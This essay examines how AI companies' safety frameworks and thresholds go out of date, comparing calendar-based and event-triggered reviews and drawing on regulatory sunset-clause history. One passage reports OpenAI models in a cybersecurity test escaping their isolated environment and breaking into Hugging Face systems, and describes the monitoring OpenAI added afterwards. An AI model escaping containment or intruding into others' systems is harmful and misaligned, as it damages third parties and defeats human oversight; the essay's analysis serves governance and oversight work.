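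It can be met in either of two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The second has several conditions:

- Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities in general to advance at double the normal rate.
- That is double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI.
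- Automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

"Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. Anthropic uses effective compute to illustrate doubling the rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, two years' progress in one year would be 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of that, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

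This threshold is problematic because it measures AI against its own past pace, which is changing and disputed. The February version referred to progress between 2018 and 2024. The current version names no years, so Anthropic has to decide which period to compare with.

The range around METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic includes values above and below the threshold. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A more precise definition would not have resolved that uncertainty.

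The comparison is harder still because, as Nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, which people usually attribute to reinforcement learning, came before AI agents were good enough to do much research. If Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 had the same cause, then automation is not the main reason for it, and the threshold still has not been met by the second route. But METR thinks automation probably is the main reason.

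The baseline raises a similar problem, because the policy refers to the fastest rate "we've observed" without specifying whether that includes other companies. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's models are now improving only somewhat faster than OpenAI's did after 2024. If OpenAI's progress counts as the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, Anthropic's current pace is far less than double that rate. Anthropic may well need to revise the policy again to settle which companies count.

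Under Anthropic's design, a company whose model crosses this threshold takes on obligations, such as getting an outside review whenever a risk report on that model has important redactions. Rewording the threshold can therefore change what Anthropic must do, as well as how clearly it describes the danger.

### What has lasted

The threshold for weapons that already exist has aged much better. The version METR quoted in March 2025 concerned models that could significantly assist people with "basic STEM backgrounds" in making or using such weapons. The July 2026 version still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, though it no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold describes a person and a harm, and neither changes much when a better model comes out. Testers can replace the experiments they use to judge whether a model meets it without changing the threshold.

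A threshold that describes a person may still not last long. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once concerned moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026, only three months after the February rewrite, the company changed it to concern well-resourced teams that would otherwise need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The change was meant to bring the threshold closer to the threat the company had in mind.

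Named roles and reporting channels, which don't depend on what a model can do, have lasted longest. Anthropic has kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer through all eight revisions of its policy, though the officer's duties have grown. Staff can still report suspected breaches anonymously, and they can choose a recipient who doesn't answer to that officer. In March 2026 Anthropic published updated reporting rules, with more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

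They can still become outdated when the company changes. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show unredacted risk reports to all its staff with regular clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. It cited the company's growth as one reason. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils with oversight duties, but Zhu notes that a later version refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

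The new phrase will probably outlast the councils' names because almost any arrangement would satisfy it. Governance rules seem durable partly because some are this vague. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a better example of a lasting commitment, since an outsider could check whether the post exists and who holds it. But the oldest framework dates only from September 2023, so no part of any framework has yet had to last the four years between the EU's full reviews.

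## Should reviews follow the calendar or events?

A safety commitment usually needs both a fixed review date and triggers that can bring the review forward. The date ensures that someone reviews the commitment even if nothing dramatic has happened, and the triggers let reviewers start without waiting months for that date if something dramatic does happen.

### What each is good for

A fixed date is easy to check. If a company promises a review by March, anyone can ask for it in April, and the company can't dispute that the deadline has passed. Staff can also book specialists and gather evidence in advance.

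Scheduled reviews also catch slow change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, describes its approach to harmful manipulation as "exploratory" and says that most of its risk tiers for loss of control may change substantially. These parts could become outdated without any single event showing it. If AI gradually changed how people form political opinions, for example, there would be no breach to investigate.

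AI progress is uneven, so reviews at fixed intervals can miss periods of rapid change. A company that reviewed its framework in February 2026 and planned the next review for February 2027 would have missed the whole rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and November. A trigger prompts a review when capabilities change, provided someone has picked the right measure to watch.

### A model of the best interval

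A simple model shows how the cost of reviewing trades off against the cost of an outdated rule. Suppose each review costs *C* and brings the rule fully up to date. The rule then starts to age, and the rate at which it does harm grows by *k* per unit of time. After a time *t* the harm rate is *kt*, so the harm over a whole interval *T* adds up to *kT*²/2. Dividing both costs by *T* gives the average cost per unit of time:

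*C*/*T* + *kT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*C*/*T*² + *k*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*C*/*k*)

If a review costs 72 units and the monthly harm grows by one unit every month, the best interval is √144, or 12 months. If the growth rate *k* is four times as high, the best interval only halves, to √36, or 6 months, because extra reviews cost money too. The interval would also halve if each review cost a quarter as much.

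Nobody knows *k* for a real safety rule, but the formula works with a rough estimate. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the cost only 25% above the minimum. Because of the square root, a guess at *k* has to be wrong by a factor of four to cause an error that large. On this model, it makes little difference whether a review comes after nine months or twelve.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI:

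- **Accelerating harm.** If *k* doubles every six months until the next review resets it, the best interval in the example falls from 12 months to about eight and a half. Mistakes also become lopsided. An interval twice too long now costs 55% more than the minimum, and one half as long as it should be costs 34% more, so it is safer to review too early than too late.
- **Delay.** If a change takes a time *c* to adopt, the average cost rises by *kc*, whatever the interval. In the example, a 12-month delay adds 12 units a month, which doubles the total cost. More frequent reviews can't recover any of that.
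- **Bad reviews.** Reviewers can get the answer wrong, or use the occasion to weaken the rule.
- **Units.** It is hard to put staff time and the risk of a catastrophe on the same scale. The formula is therefore better for comparing rules than for choosing dates. If one rule's harm grows four times as fast as another's and reviews of both cost the same, it deserves reviews twice as often.

The model can also compare scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. Suppose all change comes in sudden jumps, but harm grows at the same average rate as before. With yearly reviews, review effort and harm still total 12 units a month on average, split equally. A perfect trigger would catch every jump at once and leave only the review effort, which is 4 units a month if jumps arrive every 18 months but 24 if they arrive every three. The two methods have equal totals when jumps are six months apart.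 Triggers therefore suit large, rare changes, while small, frequent ones are better left to collect until a scheduled review. Real triggers miss some changes, which makes scheduled reviews compare more favourably than they do here.

### Triggers in company policies

The best-known numerical trigger was Anthropic's fourfold increase in effective compute. A company could reach it by doubling the computation used in training and finding algorithms that get twice as much from each operation. Until February 2026, it applied alongside a second condition, the six-month allowance for improvements made after the main training.

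Effective compute has no maximum, unlike a test score, and staff can estimate it before a model is finished. But it doesn't measure everything that makes a model more dangerous. Better tools or more time to reason can make the same trained model far more useful to an attacker, which is why Anthropic needed the second condition.

Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis between its regular reports if it finds that a released model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed in public, or that an internal model is significantly riskier. The policy sets no numerical threshold for either finding, so Anthropic must judge for itself. Once it makes the finding about an internal model, it has 30 days to publish.

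Anthropic thus replaced a calculation with a judgment, but the new rule applies directly to risk and explicitly covers internal models. In each regular risk report, Anthropic must also discuss how it decided to start using certain internal models since the last report, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned.

Naver's policy called for a test every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. If performance had doubled every 130 days, as METR's time horizons did, a sixfold rise would have taken about 11 months. The sixfold rule would have brought a test forward only if performance doubled about every 35 days or faster, so it mainly guarded against a sudden leap. Naver dropped both the quarterly test and the sixfold rule in July 2026.

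All of these triggers bring forward a test or a report, not a review of the thresholds, though a surprising result would give the company a reason to review them.

### Release and incident triggers in law

Lawmakers have mostly chosen triggers that don't require a measurement. California requires a report when a company releases a new frontier model, and the EU's code of practice calls for an updated report when a change undermines the case that a released model is safe. Outsiders can see a release, and companies can't easily dispute that it happened, but a release trigger doesn't cover models kept inside the company.

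Incidents can also start a review of the rules themselves. The EU code sensibly also counts incidents with similar models at other companies, since companies build models in similar ways and a weakness in one company's model may well exist in the others.

OpenAI's governance framework applies a version of this idea to individual decisions. When staff accept a model's risks, they document their reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". For instance, if a decision rested on a model's inability to sustain a cyberattack for more than an hour without help, the company would know to watch for that ability and to reopen the decision if it appeared. This works only if the conditions are specific, and outsiders could hold OpenAI to them only if they could read them.

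### How OpenAI came to rewrite its framework

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework is the clearest case so far of events prompting a review. When OpenAI published the current version in April 2025, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called it "a living document" that would change as the company learned more. OpenAI announced another rewrite sixteen months later.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. The company does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

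In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a different unreleased model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). The company paused some internal work on Astra to add stricter safeguards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026).

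OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August. In a post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company cited the breach and the evidence about Astra as two developments that had underscored the growing risks. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company maintained its new safety measures were not solely a response to the breach. Models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a framework that had last been updated 16 months earlier, in 2025, and still largely dated from 2023.

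OpenAI changed its practices much faster than its written commitments. On 7 August it began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. Constantin reports that the system checks every token, or piece of text, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and uses about 20% extra computation. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, paused that training for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

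On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI reached that judgment under the existing framework, so the threshold was still usable. The more serious gap was in how the company handled models it had not yet recognised as dangerous. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what that model could do.

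OpenAI has since published part of an answer in two documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI gave initial guidelines, which it expects to change, and was still working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards from research through to release. Neither document is a new Preparedness Framework, and none seems to have appeared by 5 December, 109 days after the announcement, by which time customers were using Astra models.

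OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, recommends that governments proceed in much the same way, by agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules "as capabilities evolve". Quick interim measures were surely better than waiting for a finished text. Still, it is harder to hold the company to guidelines it expects to keep changing than to a numbered version of a framework.

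California's law might not have prompted this review any sooner. OpenAI uses its governance framework, not the Preparedness Framework, to comply with the law, so the yearly review the law requires applies to the governance framework. An earlier review of the Preparedness Framework could have found the monitoring gap before the breach, but only if someone had thought to ask about unreleased models.

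### How triggers fail

A review trigger depends on a measure, and AI models keep exceeding the range of companies' measures. If a company promises a review when a test score doubles, that review can't be triggered once the score passes 50%, because no score can exceed 100%. For about six months of 2026, METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a trigger tied to longer horizons would have been useless, however fast the models improved.

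OpenAI's partial remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A test that every model passes can't rule anything out, so under this approach a saturated test leads to more caution instead of less. With Astra, OpenAI acted 25 days before it concluded that the model had reached the threshold. The drawback is false alarms, each about as burdensome as a real one. OpenAI also says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", which is weaker than a promise to do it every time.

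Another problem is that the developer usually decides whether a trigger has been met. OpenAI's decisions about thresholds rest on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A group of its leaders makes recommendations, senior management can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Outsiders have little to check these decisions against. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 text's standard for safeguards at the High level "super vague", with no indication of how much assurance would be enough.

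Anthropic's 30-day rule has a similar weakness, since the company itself decides when the 30 days begin. About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover the substance of its decisions. The reviewer could report that an analysis took 45 days instead of 30, but would have no mandate to say that Anthropic should have started counting two months earlier.

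This can go wrong even when a company is honest, as the unmonitored OpenAI model shows. Companies also don't always judge in their own favour. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level although this brought stricter safeguards and slowed its work. But by then it had a public breach to answer for, and a lenient judgment would have been risky too. It would help to rely more on triggers that outsiders can see, such as a release or a reported incident.

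Steady growth can also fail to trigger an assessment if a company compares each model only with its predecessor. Suppose it assesses any model with at least four times the effective compute of the previous one, and each new model has 20% more than the last. No model would trigger an assessment, even though the eighth new model would have 4.3 times the effective compute of the one the company started with. The company can avoid this by comparing each model with the last one it assessed in full. Anthropic's off-cycle rule similarly compares new models with those whose risks the company has analysed publicly.

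A trigger that depends on acceleration is harder to fix. One route to Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires capabilities to advance at double the normal rate. But if time horizons keep doubling every 130 days, they grow sevenfold in a year without accelerating. Some changes that make a rule outdated have nothing to do with a model's abilities, and only scheduled reviews reliably catch them. For example, attackers learn new tricks, and a hospital that once used a model to draft letters may come to depend on it for much more.

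### Whichever comes first

The usual reply to these objections is to use both calendar and event triggers, and to hold a review when the first one is reached. Anthropic's old testing rule worked this way. The table shows which trigger would have set the date at different rates of progress, with the rule's allowance for later improvements simplified to a six-month limit.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold | What sets the date |
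|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 months | The six-month limit |
| 9 times | 7.6 months | The six-month limit |
| 16 times | 6 months | Both at once |
| 81 times | 3.8 months | The fourfold trigger |

If progress had doubled from Anthropic's normal ninefold growth to 81-fold, the old rule would have made tests more frequent without anyone revising the policy. At slower rates, its calendar deadline would still have ensured a test every six months. It is a good design, and it's a pity that Anthropic and Naver, which had the clearest versions of it, both dropped theirs in 2026.

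Similar rules still exist for reviewing frameworks. Google DeepMind reviews its framework yearly or sooner, and companies that sign the EU code must do the same with theirs. Each company decides whether it has grounds for an early review, but if it misjudges, the mistake lasts at most until the next yearly review.

One important detail is whether an early review resets the clock. After a breach, staff naturally concentrate on what it exposed. OpenAI's new measures since August mostly concern cyberattacks, training and monitoring, and nothing about the Hugging Face incident would lead anyone to re-examine a threshold for biological weapons. If such a narrow review counted as the yearly one, the rest of the framework could go unexamined for almost two years. Anthropic avoids this problem with its risk reports because each off-cycle analysis covers one model and the regular report is still due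 on time. A rule for reviews could do the same by resetting the clock only after a review of the whole framework.

A good trigger can also justify a later scheduled review. If it promptly catches three quarters of the growth in harm, the *k* left for scheduled reviews falls to a quarter of its original value, and the best interval between them doubles, from 12 months to 24 in the earlier example. But lengthening the interval requires evidence that the trigger works, and so far there is little. OpenAI's monitoring depended on the company recognising which of its models were dangerous, and the company failed to recognise the one that escaped. Until companies have a better record, they should schedule reviews as if the trigger might never go off.

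## Do scheduled reviews and sunset clauses work?

Scheduled reviews have improved some important rules outside AI, but many of the reviews that governments promised left no visible result, and some may never have taken place. Sunset clauses are harder to ignore because a law ends if legislators do nothing. But legislators have often renewed such laws with little scrutiny, and have occasionally let a useful one expire. Most of the evidence is American and comes from surveys and case studies, which show how reviews fail more reliably than they show how often this happens.

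### Promised reviews that left no trace

US presidents Jimmy Carter in 1978, Ronald Reagan in 1981 and Bill Clinton in the 1990s all told federal agencies to re-examine their old rules. In 1992 George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to review every rule they had. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for the results of these initiatives and found a public record only for Bush's. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had advised on Bush's initiative, wrote that it was "difficult to pinpoint specific changes that resulted".

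McCray and colleagues collected 32 federal initiatives for revising existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They first checked whether each one had happened and had dealt with the substance of rules, not just paperwork. More than half failed this check, including six promises by agencies to review their rules every two, three or five years. The researchers could not confirm that the agencies had kept any of the six.

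An agency passed the next check only if it had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule from scratch and had a way to gather new evidence for that review. Some agencies had changed rules without finding out how well the old ones worked, while others had learned a good deal but changed nothing. For instance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published a series of studies on the effects of its safety rules, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

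Only five of the 32 passed both checks. They covered air pollution, aircraft safety, prescription drugs, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

Five in 32 is not a success rate, because the researchers found their cases by asking around, and an agency may have held a review without leaving a record that outsiders could find. Even so, the researchers found few successes when they were looking for them.

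Agencies had understandable reasons to avoid reviews. Officials told the researchers that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. A rule that may soon be softened is also harder to enforce, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. More surprisingly, outside groups rarely pressed for reviews either. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a stable rule, even a poor one, to a better rule that disrupts their plans, and that public-interest groups fear being outspent every time a rule is reopened.

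### The five-year reviews of air quality standards

The best-developed of the five programmes has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for common air pollutants every five years since 1980. Congress added the requirement at the last minute in 1977, while reconciling two versions of a bill.

Each review has a scientific stage followed by a policy stage. EPA research staff summarise what is known about a pollutant's effects on health, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new standard to the head of the agency.

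The EPA has often missed the deadline. These are its decisions on particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that people breathe in, for which it first set a standard in 1971:

| Decision | Result | Years since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Limits on particles under 10 micrometres replaced limits on all suspended particles | 16 |
| 1997 | New limits on particles under 2.5 micrometres | 10 |
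| 2006 | Tighter daily limit on the finest particles | 9 |
| 2012 | Tighter yearly limit | 6 |
| 2020 | No change | 8 |
| 2024 | Tighter yearly limit | 4 |

The EPA's lead standard fared worse. The agency set it in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, after a court had ordered a review. According to McCray and colleagues, the agency began several of its reviews only because opponents sued. The deadline mattered largely because people outside the agency could sue to enforce it.

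The late reviews still achieved a lot. New studies showed that the smallest particles did the most harm, so the reviews changed both what the EPA measured and how much of it the agency allowed. Some reviews of other pollutants relaxed a standard. Congress had also funded a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews of particulate matter, so the reviewers didn't have to rely on whatever studies already existed.

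The stakes were also high. The White House budget office attributed about three quarters of the benefits of federal regulation to the Clean Air Act, and one analyst credited particulate controls with 90% of that share. On those figures, controlling a single pollutant produced about two thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation.

McCray and colleagues suggest that an interval longer than five years might have been adequate, given the pace of the science. AI leaves less room for delay. By the slower of METR's two estimates, AI time horizons double every seven months, so they would grow about 35-fold if a review were three years late.

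### Ten-year reviews and an attempt to enforce them

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 applies to many more rules. It requires agencies to review, within ten years, any federal rule that has a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small businesses or other small bodies. The agency must consider whether the rule is still needed and how far technology and economic conditions have changed. But each agency decides which of its rules qualify, and a rule stays in force if the agency misses the review. McCray and colleagues included these reviews among their 32 initiatives, but not among the five that passed.

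In January 2021, in the last days of Donald Trump's first term, the Department of Health and Human Services tried to force itself to carry out required reviews of its regulations. Under a new rule, most of them would expire unless the department assessed them within ten years of issuing them. It would have five years to assess those already more than ten years old. The department argued that it had neglected its reviews for decades. A computer-aided search had found that 85% of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited, and that nearly 300 references in its rulebook were broken.

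Local governments and health groups sued, fearing that protections would lapse simply because nobody had assessed them. The department has about 18,000 regulations, so its staff would have had to assess thousands a year. Under President Biden, the department postponed the rule and then withdrew it in May 2022, concluding that the work involved would be far greater than originally estimated.

Because the rule never took effect, it can't show whether the threat of expiry would have produced careful reviews or hurried ones. It does show that reviews depend heavily on capacity, since a harsher penalty for missing them doesn't give an understaffed agency more people to do them.

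### State sunset laws since 1976

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed (Gersen, *Temporary Legislation*, 2007). The campaign group Common Cause helped lead the movement, which aimed to get rid of agencies and regulations that had outlived their purpose. Most of the state laws put an end date on agencies and licensing boards, not on individual rules.

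Baugus and Bose describe the usual procedure for sunset reviews in *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015). An agency typically comes up for renewal every four to twelve years. Legislative staff or state auditors review it and recommend ending it, changing it or leaving it alone. In Texas, a commission holds public hearings first, and the agency closes automatically if legislators don't act. The commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025, and legislators adopted a substantial share of its recommendations, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026).

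Enthusiasm faded quickly in many other states. Reviews took agencies and legislators a lot of time, and Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's view that they had abolished only trivial regulations, which might well have ended anyway.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a statistical comparison of the fifty states, is more favourable. It finds that sunset provisions reduce state regulation more effectively than any other kind of review it examined. This doesn't settle whether they work, because a state with fewer rules may have dropped either useless or useful ones, and states that dislike regulation may be more likely to adopt sunset laws.

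Idaho's rules lapse every year unless the legislature extends them, which is an unusually strict system. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, quotes a researcher's finding that legislators extended rules "more or less automatically". In 2019 they adjourned without passing the usual extension, and the state's entire rulebook was due to expire that summer. Agencies reissued most of it as temporary rules and let some of it expire, a cut that legislators had not planned.

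*Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) surveyed nine countries and the EU and also concluded that these clauses had so far done little to reduce regulatory burdens. It found that the results depended heavily on what reviewers had to assess. Specialists who support a rule have the advantage when reviewers assess whether it achieves its purpose, while officials who want less regulation have the advantage when reviewers assess what it costs to comply.

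Wegrich and colleagues judged success by how much regulation disappeared. This is a poor test for safety rules, because a review also succeeds when it confirms a good rule or tightens a weak one. Sunsetting appears to have worked in Australia, where most regulations issued under an Act of Parliament expire after ten years. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) reports that a review of the system after its first decade found it effective overall but recommended improvements.

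### The case for temporary laws

Laws with an end date are much older than the movement of the 1970s. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would force legislators to debate the need for an army and vote on it openly. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. James Madison replied that it was hard to tell where one generation ended, and that each expiry would bring instability and factional struggle.

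Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ in only one way, which is what happens if legislators do nothing. But that difference matters a great deal, because passing a law takes far more effort than blocking one. Gersen claims three advantages for temporary laws when legislators are unsure what to do:

- **Correcting mistakes.** Legislators decide once with poor information and again with better information. The less they know at first, the more the second decision is worth.
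- **Outlasting panic.** People tend to overestimate dangers that are new, vivid or recent. A temporary law lets legislators respond at once without committing themselves for decades.
- **Getting honest information.** Industries often know more than legislators. A lobbyist who expects to be back in three years has more reason to tell the truth.

Gersen concludes that legislators should normally prefer temporary laws when responding to newly recognised risks. Investors in new companies do something similar when they pay out money in stages and can stop if results disappoint.

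One of Gersen's own case studies only partly supports the case for temporary laws. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Congress passed a temporary law that made the federal government share insurers' losses from terrorism. Insurers had argued that terrorism, unlike a natural disaster, was too unpredictable to insure. Yet in the 1980s about 300 insurance firms had lobbied for similar help with earthquakes, and this got little attention in the hearings on terrorism. Gersen calls the episode "something of an embarrassment" for the idea that temporary laws encourage honesty. Congress did use the expiry date to tighten the programme's terms somewhat, and renewed it with another end date.

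A temporary law can also serve as an experiment, but people may behave differently because they know it will end. If a government suspends its capital gains tax for two years, investors rush to sell before the tax returns, so the effect looks larger than it would under a permanent change. If a temporary rule requires expensive equipment, companies may put off buying it, hoping the rule will lapse, so the rule looks less effective than a permanent one would be.

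The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás argues in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021) that many such experiments are so poorly designed that their results are hard to trust. (A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules.) Unless officials choose a comparison group and decide in advance what to measure, they can't tell whether the rule caused what happened next. They then have little new evidence for deciding whether to renew the rule when it expires.

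### What goes wrong at expiry

The most common complaint is that legislators renew temporary laws out of habit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 widened the government's surveillance powers, and 16 of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. Molloy and colleagues describe how Congress renewed the Act several times after very limited evaluation. They also cite an international study which found that anti-terrorism laws hardly ever expire.

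Legislatures do sometimes let laws expire. In 2007 Canada's parliament declined to extend two anti-terrorism powers passed in 2001, and they lapsed until parliament restored them in 2013. Gersen finds no general pattern in which temporary laws the US Congress renews. Congress refused to extend a tax break for legal services provided by employers, but kept a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit hardly affected hiring. Gersen describes the debate over renewing the PATRIOT Act as particularly intense, but Congress evidently argued at length without evaluating the Act properly, so a long debate is not much evidence of a good review.

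An end date can also lower the quality of the original law. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. Critics object less because they expect another chance to challenge the law. If legislators then treat the renewal as routine, nobody ever examines the law carefully. The danger is greatest in an emergency, as when Scotland's parliament passed its coronavirus law, which had a sunset clause, in one day.

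Every expiry also starts a new round of lobbying. Gersen shows that whether a temporary law takes more political effort overall depends on how much a permanent one would take. Supporters have to defend a permanent law against repeal every year, whereas opponents of a temporary one may wait for it to end. Suppose a permanent law takes 100 units of effort to pass, and a five-year law takes 60 now and 60 at renewal. With future effort discounted at 5% a year, the renewal counts as 60/1.05⁵, or 47, so the temporary law takes 107 in total. If defending the permanent law takes 2 units a year, its total over ten years is about 115, more than the temporary law's. These figures are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result.

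Wegrich and colleagues found that an end date mainly mobilises a rule's defenders, such as specialist agencies and interest groups, who are usually better organised than its opponents. A new safety rule may not yet have an agency or established group behind it, while the companies it covers already have lobbyists. If so, an expiry date would put it at more risk than the older rules in their study. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting legislation* that sunset clauses lack the benefits their supporters claim and also harm the political process.

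Companies subject to a temporary rule can't be sure that it will still apply when an investment pays off. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, acknowledges this drawback but argues that some temporary uncertainty may create more certainty in the long run, because laws that never adapt gradually stop fitting the society they govern. With an end date, companies at least know when a rule might change. They have less warning if a law expires when some condition is met, unless the condition is easy to observe.

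The most serious objection to sunset clauses is that useful protections can lapse when nobody acts. A ten-year federal ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent. In July 2023 the federal programme for protecting chemical plants against terrorists expired, although the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. One senator had blocked a quick vote, so the lapse had much more to do with Senate procedure than with any judgment about the programme.

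### Waiting, short-lived rules and irreversible harm

Economists have a more general argument for keeping decisions open, based on option value. Being able to decide later is valuable when new information may change what the decision-maker wants to do. Harris, in *Environmental Policy Making*, compares regulators to shareholders, who consider that they could sell later when they decide not to sell today. A regulator who waits or adopts a short-lived rule can also decide again later.

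Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous and unregulated, it does 100 units of harm a year. A rule that prevents all of this harm costs 30 units a year to follow, and after one year everyone will know whether the technology is dangerous. The table shows the average cost of each policy over ten years, without discounting.

| Policy | First year | Next nine years | Total |
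|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Permanent rule | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 50 | 135 | 185 |
| One-year rule, then decide | 30 | 135 | 165 |

The last two policies do better because the government pays for nine more years of regulation only if the technology turns out to be dangerous. Their 135 is half the cost of nine years of regulation at 30 a year. Waiting can be as good as a short-lived rule if the rule is expensive to set up. With a set-up cost of 40, both policies cost 205, because a government that waits avoids the set-up cost if the technology is harmless.

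Ranchordás similarly argues that, for some innovations, regulators should wait until they know more or the product is widely used. If an upcoming technology might be risky, a "sunrise clause" can set safety constraints in advance.

The argument for waiting assumes that the government can recover from a bad first year. Suppose a dangerous technology also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe in each unregulated year, with a harm of 5,000. This adds 500 a year to the expected harm. The average loss from waiting is now 435, which is worse than adopting a permanent rule at once. The average loss under the one-year rule is still 165, as long as the government renews it when it should.

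That last condition matters a great deal. If the technology is dangerous and legislators wrongly let the rule lapse for good, the extra cost over nine years is 5,130. With a review clause, which leaves the rule in force if legislators do nothing, their worst mistake would be to keep a pointless rule on a harmless technology, at a cost of 270. The first error costs 19 times as much as the second, so inaction should lead to the second.

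Evidence arrives more slowly than the invented numbers imply, because a year's experience rarely settles whether a technology is safe, especially when the danger is a rare catastrophe. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regular updating as the normal approach to new technologies but treats extreme risks separately. Regulators should first specify the extreme outcomes and then use scenarios to plan for them, because learning about a disaster from experience means waiting for it to happen.

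### Eight EU laws and fourteen criteria

The most detailed study of review provisions in recent technology law is *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025). It scores eight EU laws on the digital economy, adopted between 2022 and 2024, against fourteen criteria of how well a law can adapt. The laws include the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms), and the Cyber Resilience Act (which sets security rules for connected products). The criteria concern how regulators collect information, what prompts a review, how the law can be changed, and whether any institution is responsible for learning from experience.

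| What the law provides | Number of the eight laws |
|---|---|
| A duty to collect data on the law's effects | About 6 |
| Reports that computers can process | 2 |
| Monitoring in real time | 1, for the largest platforms |
| Concrete indicators for judging how the law performs | 2 |
| Power for anyone other than the Commission to initiate a revision | 0 |

Schrepel concludes that the EU has built "sensors without reflexes". Most of the laws require someone to gather information, but six of them use phrases such as "where appropriate" that leave the response to the Commission. The AI Act does comparatively well because it has indicators, several advisory bodies and unusually frequent reviews, but the Commission still decides whether to act. Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups start a review once an indicator passes an agreed threshold.

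Schrepel thinks some lawmakers are fantasizing when they hope to avoid the problem by choosing words broad enough to cover technologies that don't exist yet, and cites the AI Act as evidence. The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by purpose, and a court could not have placed a general-purpose model in any of its categories, even with a generous reading. Legislators had to add a new chapter, which was fairly easy only because they had not yet passed the Act.

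The example is convincing, but it also shows a limit of Schrepel's remedy. Better data and annual updates to the technical details would not have fixed the draft, because its basic categories were wrong and only legislators could replace them. Broad wording also works better for some purposes than for others. For example, a duty to prevent serious harm can still apply after a change in technology makes a list of product types useless.

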